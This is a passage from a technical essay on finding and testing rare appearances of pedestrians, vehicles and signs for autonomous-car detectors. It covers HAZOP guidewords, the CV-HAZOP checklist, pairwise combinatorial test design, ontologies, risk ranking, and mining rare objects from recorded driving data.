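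Seven of the guidewords are standard in every HAZOP. The others cover space and time, and two of those are also useful here. The lorry examples in this table are new.

| Guideword | Meaning | A lorry that fits |
|---|---|---|
| NO | No information available | Matt black, reflecting almost no light |
| MORE | Greater than expected | Has a load far longer than its trailer |
| LESS | Smaller than expected | A cab driving without its trailer |
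| AS WELL AS | Something additional | Has a car on its flatbed |
| PART OF | Only part present | Has lost its front panels in a crash |
| REVERSE | Opposite of what is intended | Travels backwards behind a tow truck |
| OTHER THAN | Complete substitution | Built to look like a giant bottle |
| WHERE ELSE | In an unexpected place | Stands on a pavement |
| CLOSE | Nearer than expected | Touches the lorry in front |

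### Six entries about single objects

Each row of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* contains a location, a guideword, a parameter, a meaning, a consequence and a risk. The wording is general because the list is meant for any vision system, so the analyst has to supply the road examples. Six rows from the "Object" part cover much of what makes a lorry, a pedestrian or a sign look strange.

| Entry | Combination | What is unusual | Listed risk | Road example |
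|---|---|---|---|---|
| 346 | MORE, orientation | Orientation is more unusual than expected | Not correctly recognised | Lorry on its side |
| 351 | REVERSE, orientation | Orientation is opposite to the usual one | Not recognised, or recognised with the wrong orientation | Pickup towed backwards |
| 319 | AS WELL AS, size | Unusual ratio of length, width and height | No object reported | Lorry on its side |
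| 375 | LESS, complexity | Features expected of its kind are missing | Parts not correctly recognised | Lorry seen only from its roof; costume that hides face and legs |
| 455 | OTHER THAN, texture | Completely different texture | Confused with something else, or not recognised | Person in a fur costume |
| 452 | AS WELL AS, texture | Texture resembles the silhouette of another object | False alarm | Stop sign printed on a billboard or shirt |

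The overturned lorry matches three entries, each suggesting a different reason for a miss. Falling over changes the lorry's proportions as well as its orientation, from about 2.5 metres wide and 4 metres high to 4 metres wide and 2.5 metres high. If the roof faces the car, the wheels, windows and lights are hidden too. A team could separate these effects by testing the detector on an upright dummy lorry with plain panels over its wheels and windows. If the detector misses that too, the missing features are enough to cause the failure, and footage of upright but featureless lorries might help as much as footage of overturned ones.

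Costumes also come under more than one entry. A gorilla suit changes the surface and hides the face but leaves the proportions roughly human, while an inflatable dinosaur suit changes the proportions too. "Costume" is therefore too coarse for a list of test cases, since a detector could recognize a person in a gorilla suit and miss one in a dinosaur suit.

Entry 452 describes a different kind of mistake. A detector may find the person in the stop-sign shirt but also report a stop sign, causing the car to brake for no reason. Whether the printed sign is a rare appearance depends on the label definition. If "traffic sign" covers only real signs, the print fails the first question of the membership test and belongs on a separate list of causes of false alarms. If the definition includes pictures of signs, the detector is right to report it, and a later program must work out that it doesn't apply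 to the road.

Many rows only refer to another row, and a few contain only the word "MISSING", so the number of rows is a poor measure of how many hazards the list covers.

### A person carrying a bicycle

A person with a bicycle on their shoulder doesn't quite fit any single-object entry, because the person and the bicycle may each look normal. The problem is their arrangement, which the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* covers in its "Objects" part. Eight entries there describe relevant situations, which lead to three different errors.

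Most of these entries concern merging. Entries 594 and 595 describe objects that are closer together than expected or in direct contact, so the algorithm may mistake them for a single different object. In entry 566, two objects are intertwined and share the same centre point. In entry 576, the gap between two objects is so small that the algorithm is more likely to detect one object than two. In entry 543, the algorithm may interpret parts of different objects as an object that doesn't exist. On a road, an obvious example would be a falsely detected cyclist.

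The checklist also covers changes in the order of objects. Entry 580 is for two objects that have swapped their expected positions, such as a bicycle above a person, when a detector trained on cyclists will have seen the person above the bicycle. Entry 618 is for reversed occlusion, in which B hides A although A usually hides B. A rider's leg normally hides part of the bicycle's frame, but when somebody carries the bicycle on the side facing the car, the frame and wheels hide part of the person. The risk listed in the checklist is that the algorithm takes B for A, and the car then detects a bicycle without a person.

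Entry 636 describes a nearer object that covers only the inner part of a more distant one, leaving the distant object's whole silhouette visible. The algorithm may treat the nearer object as part of the distant one. A pedestrian holding a folding bicycle against their chest would be an example. This is the mildest of the errors, because the detector still reports a pedestrian.

The three errors call for different checks. A test that only records whether the detector found "something" would miss all three, although a wrong class can lead to a wrong forecast, as it did in Tempe. The checklist does not show which error is most likely, but it gives the analyst reasons to test the bicycle in front of the body, behind it and overhead, which a single entry called "person with bicycle" would not.

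### The pedestrian class in full

The checklist is too general to use as a list of pedestrians. It has to be turned into a small set of attributes, each with a few values, so that every pedestrian has exactly one value of each attribute. The set below is an example, and another team could reasonably choose a different one.

The attributes come from the checklist's parameters. Orientation becomes posture. Size, complexity and texture become one attribute, outline or clothing, because a costume usually changes several of them at once. The parameters for several objects (number, positions and occlusion) become three attributes: load carried, device used and grouping. Light and weather are not attributes because the analyst records them separately.

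The next step is to apply the guidewords to each attribute. Here is the complete result for posture, where the expected value is a person standing or walking upright:

- NO: a person whose posture cannot be made out. This is a hard case rather than a rare one, so it adds nothing.
- MORE: a person stretched to full height with raised arms. The body is still upright, so this stays within the expected value.
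- LESS: a person who is crouching, kneeling or sitting. This becomes a value.
- AS WELL AS: one person in two postures at once. This is meaningless for one body, but it suggests a child on an adult's shoulders, which belongs under grouping.
- PART OF: a worker standing in a manhole, visible from the waist up. To a camera this looks much like a person behind a low wall, which is probably common in the data, so the analyst leaves it out until a count shows otherwise.
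- REVERSE: a person bent double, with their head at hip height or lower. This becomes a value.
- OTHER THAN: a person lying on the road. This becomes a value.

Only three of the seven guidewords produced new values. The discarded ones still have to be recorded with the reason for discarding them, which may turn out to be wrong. For example, a reviewer who knows that the car will operate near roadworks might well restore the case of the worker in the manhole.

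The same procedure gives these values for all five attributes:

| Attribute | Expected value | Deviations, with the guideword that produced each |
|---|---|---|
| Posture (4) | Upright | Crouching, kneeling or sitting (LESS); bent double (REVERSE); lying (OTHER THAN) |
| Outline or clothing (4) | Ordinary clothes, with head, torso and legs distinct | Enlarged outline, such as an inflatable costume (MORE); features hidden, such as under a long poncho (LESS); appearance of something else, such as an animal costume (OTHER THAN) |
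| Load carried (4) | Nothing, or a small bag | Long object, such as a ladder (MORE); large flat object that hides part of the body, such as a mattress (PART OF); object associated with another class, such as a bicycle (AS WELL AS) |
| Device used (3) | None | Walking aid, such as crutches or a rollator (AS WELL AS); device that carries the person, such as a wheelchair or skateboard (OTHER THAN) |
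| Grouping (3) | Alone, or clearly separate from others | Two people in contact who form one outline (CLOSE); dense group with overlapping outlines (MORE) |

Several of these values need a written rule. An inflatable dinosaur has both an enlarged outline and the appearance of something else, and the appearance of something else takes priority. A bicycle that somebody pushes counts as a load, since the person isn't riding it. If the developers' label definitions put skateboarders in a class other than pedestrians, the skateboarder example has to move to that class.

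Some deviations affect only how a person moves. Applying the guideword FASTER to the device, for example, gives a person on an electric scooter. The scooter's appearance is already covered under "device that carries the person", so only its movement remains to be considered, and that concerns the forecasting program.

The table has 18 values, 13 of which are deviations. Together the 18 values allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 576 combinations. Many of these are absurd, and choosing among them is a separate task. Keeping the values few is a good idea because each added value can raise the total sharply. Separating wheelchairs from skateboards would be sensible, since they look nothing alike, but the extra value would raise the total to 768.

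### Vehicles and signs

Vehicles need fewer changes to the checklist, because they are rigid and its parameters fit them well. A short version has four attributes:

- orientation: on its side (MORE), or towed backwards (REVERSE)
- shape: overhanging load (MORE), parts missing after a crash (PART OF), or built to look like something else (OTHER THAN)
- surface: mirror-like tank (MORE, reflectance), or a lifelike picture of a street across the rear doors (AS WELL AS, texture)
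- grouping: cars on a transporter (CLOSE)

Signs raise a difficulty that the other classes don't, because altering a sign's appearance can change its meaning. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian in any posture or costume, so the correct answer stays the same. But an arrow sign that has rotated 180 degrees points the other way, and a speed limit of 80 with tape over part of the 8 may look like 30. Drivers should ignore a sign that a road crew has covered with a bag, even though its shape and position are familiar.

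The analyst therefore has to write down the correct response along with each deviation. If a detector reported the slipped arrow accurately, the car would still go the wrong way. The correct response has to come from another source, perhaps the map or the road layout.

Position produces the most awkward cases. The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* covers an object that is out of place for its surroundings (entry 283) and an object in a "forbidden" location (entry 286), which could lead a vision system to misinterpret the scene entirely. A stop sign on a pole in the back of a pickup and a stop sign in a road worker's hand are both real signs in odd places, but traffic should ignore the first and must obey the second. Each therefore needs its own entry with its own expected response.

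### Expected by whom?

The entries depend heavily on phrases such as "unusual" and "other than expected". These phrases cause no difficulty in a chemical plant, because the design documents specify the flow through each pipe, but a learned detector has no such document. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) points out that developers do not explicitly specify what a machine-learning component does, since the component learns it from data, and that this is a challenge for classical safety engineering.

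In practice, "expected" then means whatever the analyst expects. The analyst may find a handstand remarkable and an umbrella ordinary, even though the training set contains few examples of either. It would be better to define the expected form as the one that is common in the training set, and to count how often each form appears there.

In an invented example, a training set contains 200,000 pedestrian tracks, and the team regards a value as scarce if fewer than 100 tracks show it. Tagging every track would take too long, so annotators tag a random sample of 12,000 for posture.

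| Posture | Tracks in the sample | Estimate for the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | 11,700 | 195,000 |
| Crouching, kneeling or sitting | 276 | 4,600 |
| Bent double | 24 | 400 |
| Lying | 0 | Probably no more than 50 |

To get the last estimate, suppose a fraction p of all tracks have a given value. The chance that a random sample of n tracks contains none of them is about (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. With n = 12,000, that is 0.025% of the tracks, or 50 of the 200,000, so lying people are scarce under the team's definition. If the annotators had tagged only 3,000 tracks and found none, the limit would have been 200, and the team could not have drawn that conclusion.

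People bent double are not scarce, although this case, generated with the guideword REVERSE, sounds unusual. The value "bent double" should still stay in the table, because a person bent double under a mattress may be scarce even if neither feature is scarce on its own. The limit of 100 is a judgement, and a team could choose a better one after measuring how recall changes with the number of examples.

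The team should also subdivide the values it considers ordinary and count the examples in each subdivision. "Ordinary clothes" might include 150,000 people in T-shirts and almost nobody in a winter coat with the hood up. No guideword would lead the team to the coat, because nobody on the team considers it a deviation.

The annotated boxes already contain the measurements for some attributes. A computer can calculate the ratio of height to width for every lorry and report where a new one would rank. Lidar boxes usually record an object's heading but not whether it has rolled over, so a search by orientation (entry 346) would not find an overturned lorry. A search by proportions (entry 319) might, because overturning reduces the lorry's ratio of height to width from 1.6 to about 0.6.

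### Checking datasets against the list

Zendel and colleagues tested their checklist on stereo vision, which calculates distances from the differences between two camera images. They used three public datasets, one of road scenes (KITTI) and two of indoor scenes (Middlebury 2006 and 2014).

Six experts first decided which of the 947 entries applied. They rejected 552, could not decide about 106 from the images alone, and kept 289. They then searched each dataset for at least one example of every remaining hazard and marked where it appeared. KITTI contained the most hazards, as expected of the largest set and the one from the least controlled surroundings. Many effects of multiple light sources, of the medium and of the sensor were missing from all three sets. The entry for each missing hazard describes the image needed to fill that gap.

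The team then ran six stereo programs and compared their errors inside the marked areas with their errors elsewhere. All six did worse in the marked areas, and the difference was statistically significant for every program except one of the more complex ones. Boxes of the same size at random positions gave about the same error as whole images, so the size of the areas did not explain the difference. The results for KITTI were erratic, partly because its reference distances were sparse in the places the experts had marked.

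This is decent evidence that the entries describe real difficulties for stereo vision. We can learn little from it about strange pedestrians, because most of the hazards in the images involved too much light, too little light, plain surfaces or objects hiding one another, and a stereo program doesn't have to recognise anything. The experiment also had no comparison group. Experienced researchers might have marked equally difficult areas without a checklist, so the results don't show how much the guidewords contributed.

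In this trial, one example was enough to count a hazard as present. That standard would be far too low for measuring coverage of rare appearances, given how little Alcorn and colleagues' retrained network improved on objects it hadn't seen.

### Guidewords for what the car reports

Molloy and McDermid apply guidewords to the output that the perception software passes to the decision-making software. NO means that the car fails to report a relevant object. AS WELL AS means that it reports something that isn't there, such as when a Tesla displayed a cloud as a lorry. OTHER THAN means that it reports the wrong class, and their example is a Tesla that identified the moon as an amber traffic light. They drop BEFORE and AFTER because the order in which the software identifies objects matters less than what it finally reports. They add INTERMITTENT for an object that appears in some images but not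 others, or whose class keeps changing.

They use the Tempe crash as an example of INTERMITTENT, which fits well. They also use it for LATE, because they say the system identified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, the system never identified her as a pedestrian and instead forecast a collision at that point, so LATE fits the forecast rather than the pedestrian label.

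The analysis starts from a driving scenario, such as keeping to the centre of a lane on a motorway, because the same error can be harmless on one road and fatal on another. For each deviation, it records the hazard, consequences, causes and any resulting safety requirement. Some of these requirements are simple. For example, applying the guideword REVERSE to the distance to the vehicle ahead would put that vehicle behind or inside the car, so the software should reject such a value.

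The two methods fit together. In the worked tables for lane centring, the causes are as broad as "incorrect interpretation of camera data". The entries of CV-HAZOP can make them specific. Here is how the combination might look for a person carrying a bicycle across a city street:

| Guideword | What the car reports | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| NO | Nothing | It doesn't brake |
| OTHER THAN | A cyclist | It expects the person to continue along the lane |
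| INTERMITTENT | A pedestrian and a cyclist by turns | It recalculates the forecast each time |
| LATE | A pedestrian, but only at close range | It brakes too late |
| AS WELL AS | A pedestrian and a separate cyclist | It brakes or swerves for a cyclist who isn't there |

This table is short because a report can be wrong in only a limited number of ways. Molloy and McDermid suggest that experience might reduce several of their guidewords to "false positive" and "false negative". A complete list of output errors is fairly easy to write, but it doesn't include the unusual appearances that might cause them, such as costumes, ladders or overturned lorries. An analyst who used only this method would know what missing a pedestrian could lead to, but not which pedestrians to test.

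### Guidewords for the development process

Qi and colleagues extend HAZOP to cover how developers build the detector. Their method has three levels: the whole system, the life cycle of the machine-learning component (collecting data, labelling, choosing settings, deployment), and the inside of the network. They redefine some guidewords for the life cycle, so that LESS means less data and PART OF means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. They also add others, including WRONG, INCOMPLETE, PERTURBED (for data that an attacker has altered) and INCAPABLE (for data that cannot be labelled).

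At this level, a rare appearance is a deviation. "Less data", applied to collecting recordings, describes the shortage of recordings that show people in costumes. "Part of a definition", applied to labelling, describes instructions that don't specify whether a person carrying a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. If annotators label such people differently from one recording to the next, more recordings will not make the detector consistent. The remedy is a clearer instruction, which costs much less than a month of filming.

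The evidence for the method is thin. The case study covers an underwater vehicle that finds a dock, without comparing the method to an ordinary HAZOP of the same vehicle. Many rows give "low prediction accuracy" as the hazard, which is too coarse to capture failures on rare appearances. The links between levels are also weak. Qi and colleagues suggest that a guideword shared by two levels may indicate a causal connection, but they concede that experts choose guidewords subjectively and may use different ones for the same cause. A safety analyst could still usefully spend an afternoon on the life-cycle level, but the level inside the network, with entries such as an unsuitable learning rate, does little to help find pedestrians with unusual appearances.

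### Drafting entries with a language model

All these methods take a lot of expert time. A large language model, given the attributes and guidewords, could draft a case for every cell of the grid in minutes. Somebody would still have to check the drafts, so the team needs to measure whether they are worth reading.

A team can have experts and the model fill in the same cells separately. In an invented example, the experts find 40 kinds of rare appearance, the model proposes 90, and 30 are on both lists. The model has found 75% of the experts' kinds. The experts then review its other 60 proposals, accept 15 as new and reject 45 as duplicates or impossible.

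The 75% should be compared with the overlap between two groups of experts, whose lists would also differ. If the two groups shared only 60% of their kinds, 75% would be a good result for the model. Measuring agreement also can't reveal a kind that both the experts and the model missed. To find those, the team needs outside cases, such as recalls and crash reports. These should have been published after the model's training data end, because a model that proposes "pickup towed backwards" may have had reports of Waymo's recall in its training data.

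## Cutting the combinations to a finite list

The five pedestrian attributes allow 576 combinations, and a team that recorded each one with several people in several places would need thousands of staged recordings. Software testers often shorten such lists by pairwise testing, in which every pair of values from different attributes occurs in at least one test, but many larger combinations never occur. Pairwise coverage is the share of all such pairs that a set of tests includes.

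### Sixteen tests for 129 pairs

Posture, outline and load have four values each, while device and grouping have three. That gives the following pairs of values:

- posture, outline and load with one another: 3 × 16 = 48
- each of those three with device and with grouping: 6 × 12 = 72
- device with grouping: 9

The team needs at least 16 tests to cover all 129 pairs. Posture and outline alone have 16 pairs, and each test shows only one of them. This minimum is higher than the 13 tests you get by dividing the total by the ten pairs in each test.

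Sixteen are also enough, because there is a known orthogonal array with 16 rows and five columns of four values, in which any two columns contain each of their 16 pairs exactly once. The team can build it by numbering the values of each attribute from 0 in the order of the attribute table and taking every combination of posture *a* and outline *b*. The load is then *a* ⊕ *b*, where ⊕ adds binary digits without carrying, so 1 ⊕ 3 = 2. The device is *a* ⊕ *d*, with *d* = 0, 2, 3, 1 for *b* = 0, 1, 2, 3, and the grouping is *a* ⊕ *g*, with *g* = 0, 3, 1, 2. Device and grouping have no value numbered 3, so the team can replace each 3 in those columns with any of the attribute's other values without losing a pair.

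Here are six of the 16 tests, including all four with a bicycle:

| Test | Posture | Outline | Load | Device | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upright | Ordinary | Nothing | None | Alone |
| 4 | Upright | Something else | Bicycle | Walking aid | Dense group |
| 7 | Crouching or sitting | Features hidden | Bicycle | Carries the person | Alone |
| 10 | Bent double | Enlarged | Bicycle | None | Two in contact |
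| 13 | Lying | Ordinary | Bicycle | Any | Any |
| 16 | Lying | Something else | Nothing | Carries the person | Two in contact |

Some of these are odd but possible. Test 7 could be someone in a poncho sitting in a wheelchair with a folding bicycle on their lap.

### Removing impossible combinations

Nobody can carry a bicycle while lying down, so the team has to replace test 13. No other test shows a lying person in ordinary clothes, or a bicycle with someone in ordinary clothes, so the replacement takes two tests, one with a lying person who carries nothing and one with an upright person with a bicycle. Excluding the impossible pair reduces the combinations from 576 to 540 and the pairs from 129 to 128, but it raises the number of tests to 17.

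No arrangement can bring the total back to 16 tests. With 16, each posture and each load would have to appear exactly four times. The four tests with a lying person could use only three loads, so two of them would share one, say "nothing". That would leave only two tests with "nothing" for the other three postures, so one of those postures would never be paired with it.

Lying people can't carry ladders or mattresses either. Splitting those two tests in the same way leaves 468 combinations, 126 pairs and 19 tests.

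An exclusion can also remove a real case. Someone who has tripped and is lying under the bicycle they were pushing isn't carrying it, but a camera records much the same shapes. The team should add this case by hand, which brings the total to 20 tests.

### What the pairs guarantee

If a single value or a pair of values is enough to make the detector fail, at least one test contains it. A single picture may still not show the failure, because a tilt of about 8° could change the output of the classifier that Alcorn and colleagues tested. Each test is therefore best treated as a description of several recordings.

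A failure that occurs only when three values appear together can go undetected. Suppose a detector can recognise a person from any one of height, legs or torso. Kneeling reduces a person's height, a poncho hides the legs and a mattress hides the torso. The detector would find a person with any two of these changes but miss a kneeling person in a poncho with a mattress, and none of the 20 tests shows that combination. Without exclusions, the attributes allow 460 triples of values, and the original 16 tests contain at most 160 of them.

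Some of the missing triples are ordinary. In the original array, an upright posture and ordinary clothes appear together only in test 1, where the person carries nothing. Splitting test 13 adds an upright person with a bicycle, but still no test has someone in ordinary clothes walking upright with a ladder. Most tests combine several oddities, so a failure in test 4, for example, would not show whether the costume, the bicycle, the crutches or the crowd caused it. A test for each of the 13 deviations on its own is therefore worth adding. The split array already has two of these, so adding the other 11 brings the total to 31.

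Most of the evidence on whether testing all pairs is enough comes from conventional software. According to Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), testing all pairs could have detected 97% of 109 flaws in recalled medical devices, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In a web server that Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) describe, one or two values caused roughly 70% of the failures, and three or fewer caused almost 90%. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that testing all pairs is not enough because some failures need three or more values. These percentages may not apply to neural networks, which don't consist of explicit conditions that a programmer wrote.

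Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, looked for such failures in image classifiers. They used combinatorial testing to choose descriptions, generated pictures of each with a text-to-image model, and ranked the descriptions by how little probability the classifier gave to the correct label. ICCV Daily (2023) quotes one description that VGG16, an older classifier, got wrong: "rear views of small orange minivans in front of snowy forest". This is probably the group of minivans that VGG16 labelled as snowplows unusually often. The description contains at least four values, but orange paint and snow alone may have been enough to cause the error, in which case a pairwise set could have revealed it. Generated pictures don't always match their description, so Metzen and colleagues used the median score for each group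 to keep a few bad pictures from deciding the ranking.

### Measuring coverage in driving images

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, adapted the idea to driving data. They consider only *k* attributes of a dataset at a time. With *k* = 2 and equal weights, this is pairwise coverage. Twenty attributes with three values each give 3,486,784,401 combinations but only 1,710 pairs of values.

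They also give each value a weight, and a pair needs as many examples as the product of its two weights. If a team gave "bicycle" a weight of 3 and "dense group" a weight of 2, it would need six examples of a bicycle in a dense group. This is a sensible way to require more recordings of dangerous forms, although the weights are a matter of judgement.

Their demonstration started with five images and six attributes, such as weather and the number of lanes. A program repeatedly chose the scene that would fill the most gaps, and a simulator produced it. Six new images filled every gap except one impossible pair (driving in the second lane of a road that has only one). Cheng and colleagues report no detection results for these images, so the demonstration shows that a team can fill the gaps with few new images, but it doesn't show that the gaps contained failures.

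*Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, by Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, applied the method to a child crossing at an intersection. Ten attributes allowed 11,520 combinations. PICT, a free program that lets users write rules to exclude combinations, covered every pair of attribute values with 21 tests and every triple with 73. By comparison, 21 tests drawn at random missed about 28 of the 321 pairs, and even 100 random tests sometimes missed one or two. Recorded driving would probably miss more, because some values rarely occur on the road.

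They also measured coverage in two public datasets by recording which classes appear in each image. The Cityscapes training images covered 89.8% of the pairs and the larger AEV dataset covered 96.4%. We can learn almost nothing about rare appearances from these figures, because an image with a person in a bear costume counts only as "person present". Most public datasets don't record pedestrians' posture, outline or load, so annotators would have to tag these before anyone could measure coverage of them.

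Later work has applied coverage to simulation. *WM-Cov* (2026) combines coverage of single features with coverage of selected pairs, such as behaviour and type of failure. It concerns how a driving scenario unfolds, so it would complement a list of appearances rather than replace one.

### Ontologies

A table of attributes can't express some relations. If a test contains "large flat object" and "two people in contact", one person may be carrying a mattress beside a friend, or both may be carrying it between them. An ontology can distinguish these cases. It is a machine-readable vocabulary of objects, their properties and the permitted relations between them.

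An ontology of pedestrians might state that a ladder is a long object, that people can carry objects, and that a person lying down carries nothing. A program could then generate the permitted combinations. The analyst would write the rule about people lying down once, and it would also apply to any object added later.

General reference works can supply part of the vocabulary. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024) covers the forms of one class, emergency vehicles. It took a list of them from a public knowledge base and extended it with help from Wikipedia. The result has six categories, including fire vehicles and tow trucks, and a dataset passes the check only if it contains the intended share of each. This method should work well for forms that have a name, but it is less likely to produce descriptions such as "lorry on its side".

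Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner (2022), in *One Ontology to Rule Them All*, built an ontology for all the corner-case levels of Breitenstein and colleagues' taxonomy. It has 100 classes and 683 axioms, or statements that connect the classes. A designer describes a scenario with ready-made functions, and software converts the description into a file that a simulator can run. Because all scenarios use the same vocabulary, the software can also merge two of them, such as one with a crowd of runners and one with an erratic cyclist in the opposite lane.

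Bogdoll and colleagues took these cases from the literature, online videos and brainstorming, not from the ontology. They chose eight, then made two more by combining cases. Only one, in which traffic signs fall onto the road, clearly shows a known class in an odd place or form. Adding new objects to the simulator caused technical problems, so they could use only those it already contained. This is a serious restriction for an analyst who needs unusual objects such as inflatable dinosaurs. Bogdoll and colleagues also did not test a detector on the scenarios.

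An ontology doesn't determine how detailed the list should be. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) defines training data as complete if they include every concept the ontology permits, but doesn't specify the right level of detail. An analyst could therefore make the data complete by deleting the missing concepts from the ontology.

### Merging forms into kinds

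The level of detail needs a rule that refers to the car rather than to the vocabulary. Two forms can count as one kind if the vehicle should respond to both in the same way and the detector represents them alike. Both conditions matter:

- A person carrying a mattress and a person carrying a door call for the same response. If the detector also represents them alike, they form one kind.
- A person in a gorilla suit and a person in an inflatable dinosaur suit call for the same response, but the detector may represent them differently. They stay separate.
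- A stop sign in a road worker's hand and one on the back of a pickup may look the same to the detector, but they call for different responses. They stay separate too.

The team can check the condition about representation with embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each object. If the embedding of a person with a mattress is usually at least as close to that of a person with a door as to that of another person with a mattress, the detector does not separate the two forms. This check can mislead if the network has learned neither form and gives both embeddings close to those of hedges. Training on one form and measuring whether recall improves on the other is a safer test, because the network that Alcorn and colleagues retrained learned mostly about particular objects.

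*Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (Cheng and Yan, 2021) treats any such grouping as provisional. Cases with the same value for every attribute are believed to be equivalent until their test results differ. In the paper's example, a detector finds vehicles ahead by day but misses a white lorry in heavy snow. The team can repair the detector or refine the categories by separating white vehicles from others and adding an attribute for snow. If a detector misses a pedestrian, it would be wise to do both.

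Splitting a value often requires little extra testing. If the analyst separates wheelchairs from skateboards, 16 tests still cover every pair when nothing is excluded, because the fourth device fits in the cells that the team could fill freely. If the team has already made those recordings with other devices, it needs four new recordings.

### Ranking the kinds

Pairwise testing treats common and extremely rare combinations alike. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which deals with automated trains, therefore adds the probability of each case to the ontology. Frequency alone is a poor guide to danger, so a ranking should combine exposure (how often the car will meet the kind), severity (how bad a collision would be) and the consequence of the likely wrong label.

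Here is an invented ranking for a city robotaxi. The score is the product of the three numbers in each row.

| Kind | Encounters per million km | Likely wrong report | Chance per encounter that this causes a collision | Severity, 1 to 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people arm in arm | 500 | One pedestrian | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Person pushing a bicycle | 20 | Cyclist riding along the lane | 1 in 500 | 5 | 0.2 |
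| Person lying on the road | 0.5 | Nothing, or flat debris | 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.5 |

People arm in arm rank last, even though the car encounters them a thousand times as often as people lying on the road. The severity is also low, because a car that detects one pedestrian instead of two will still brake for them. It may not brake at all if it misclassifies a person lying on the road as debris.

All these inputs are rough, so the analyst should check how much errors in them would change the ranking. If people lying down were five times rarer than assumed, their score would fall to 0.1, below that of people pushing bicycles but still ten times that of people arm in arm. The order of the top two is therefore uncertain, but people arm in arm are fairly certain to stay last. The score is useful for choosing what to test first, but it isn't a good reason to delete a kind, because the chance of a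 collision is a guess until someone has tested the detector.

### Estimating the relevance of errors

Breitenstein and colleagues propose a way to calculate relevance from images in *What Does Really Count?*. They start from a network that labels every pixel and measure the overlap between its regions and the correct ones. The usual score treats all wrong pixels equally. Theirs multiplies each wrong pixel by a weight:

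weighted overlap = correct pixels / (correct pixels + sum of the weights of wrong pixels)

With 80 correct pixels, 20 wrong ones and a weight of 1, the result is 80/100 = 0.80. If the wrong pixels have a weight of 2, it falls to 80/120 ≈ 0.67. The weight of a pixel combines five criteria:

- how many people and riders are nearby
- how uncertain the network is about its label
- how unusual the place is for the class that the network reports
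- how soon the car would reach the object at an assumed 50 km/h
- how costly the confusion would be, based on injuries and their monetary cost, with "road" in place of a person among the worst

They tested the score by relabelling part of a person as "road" in the network's output for one image. The ordinary overlap was 60.67%, close to the average of 61.47% for single images, so the error was hard to detect from it. The weighted overlap was 56.03%.

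The results for individual types of corner case are less convincing because the test set had only three images of each type. For changes of place or weather, weighting lowered the overlap from 54.06% to 48.98%. For unusual single objects, weighting raised the overlap slightly, from 80.12% to 80.46%, but three images are too few to conclude that such objects matter little.

The time and cost criteria are the most useful for ranking rare appearances, since they correspond to severity and the consequence of a wrong label. The uncertainty criterion could be harmful, because networks are sometimes confidently wrong about unfamiliar forms, and the method would then give the error less weight. The method also leaves out exposure, which the analyst has to estimate separately.

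### Attributes that nobody chose

A serious objection to this procedure is that the analyst's choice of attributes decides what the tests can find, and even what "full pairwise coverage" means. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about images, states that "The factorization determines the guarantee". If the analyst merged posture and outline into one attribute with 16 values, full pairwise coverage would take at least 64 tests instead of 16, because every combination of posture and outline would have to be tested with every load. If the analyst left out posture, the tests could reach 100% coverage without including anyone lying down.

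A network can supply the attributes instead, which reduces the dependence on the analyst's imagination. *CIT4DNN* applies combinatorial testing to the internal variables of an image-generating model to look for rare inputs that reveal faults. However, these variables may not correspond to anything like posture or load, and the model may also represent forms poorly if they were scarce in its training data.

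The better reply is that the list must be able to grow. Suppose a car fails to detect a runner wrapped in a foil blanket after a marathon. No attribute describes a mirror-like surface, and people could wear foil with any posture, load or device, so the analyst adds a sixth attribute, surface, with the values "fabric" and "mirror-like". That adds 36 pairs to the 126. The existing tests already cover the 18 new pairs that include fabric, so coverage falls from 100% to 144 of 162 pairs, or 89%. Four new tests bring it back to 100%. Cheng and Yan prove more generally that, for pairwise testing, the number of extra tests needed after such a refinement grows at most in proportion to the number of attributes, if the number of values stays fixed.

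Gladisch and colleagues found a similar effect with a much larger model of roads. Their 420 tests covered 15 attributes. When they added road friction, they needed 63 more tests, because all the old ones assumed normal friction. When they instead gave the old tests random friction values, nine out of ten trials needed no new tests. If a team varies clothing, places and materials in its recordings even where no attribute requires it, and notes what it used, the recordings may already cover an attribute added later. The analyst will still not know to add "surface" until a car has encountered the foil blanket and someone has noticed the error.

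## Finding rare examples in recorded driving

Once "person in a costume" is on the list, the team needs real recordings of such people to train and test the detector. The company's archive probably has some already. But according to *SMc2f* (2026), a paper on searching driving data, a single vehicle can generate terabytes of data per hour, so nobody can watch it all.

Searching by label fails to pick out rare examples. In annotated recordings, a search for "pedestrian" returns the costumed person along with every other pedestrian, which in the invented training set means all 200,000 tracks. Most recordings have no human labels, only the detector's. If the detector labelled the costumed person as something else or drew no box at all, the search will miss them.

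### Rareness as low density

The method of Jiang and colleagues uses the detector's internal features, which may differ for an unusual object even when its label does not. It has seven steps:

1. Train a detector on the recordings that already have human labels.
2. Run it on these recordings and on the unlabelled ones. For each box it draws, take the matching part of the network's last feature map (a view of the scene from above) and keep the highest value of each feature. This gives the object's embedding.
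3. Shorten the embedding with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which objects differ most, and rescale the remaining numbers to the same spread.
4. Train a normalising flow on the shortened embeddings to estimate how densely objects lie around any point.
5. Give each object a rareness score of −log p(x), where p(x) is the estimated density at its embedding x.
6. Send the object with the highest score to an annotator, who checks that it exists and labels its whole track. Discard all other boxes that overlap this track, and continue with the next object until the labelling budget runs out.
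7. Let a program label the remaining tracks, and retrain the detector on everything.

A normalising flow is a neural network that computes a reversible function. Training adjusts the function until it turns the irregular cloud of embeddings x into points z that follow a standard bell curve in every direction. The density at x then follows from

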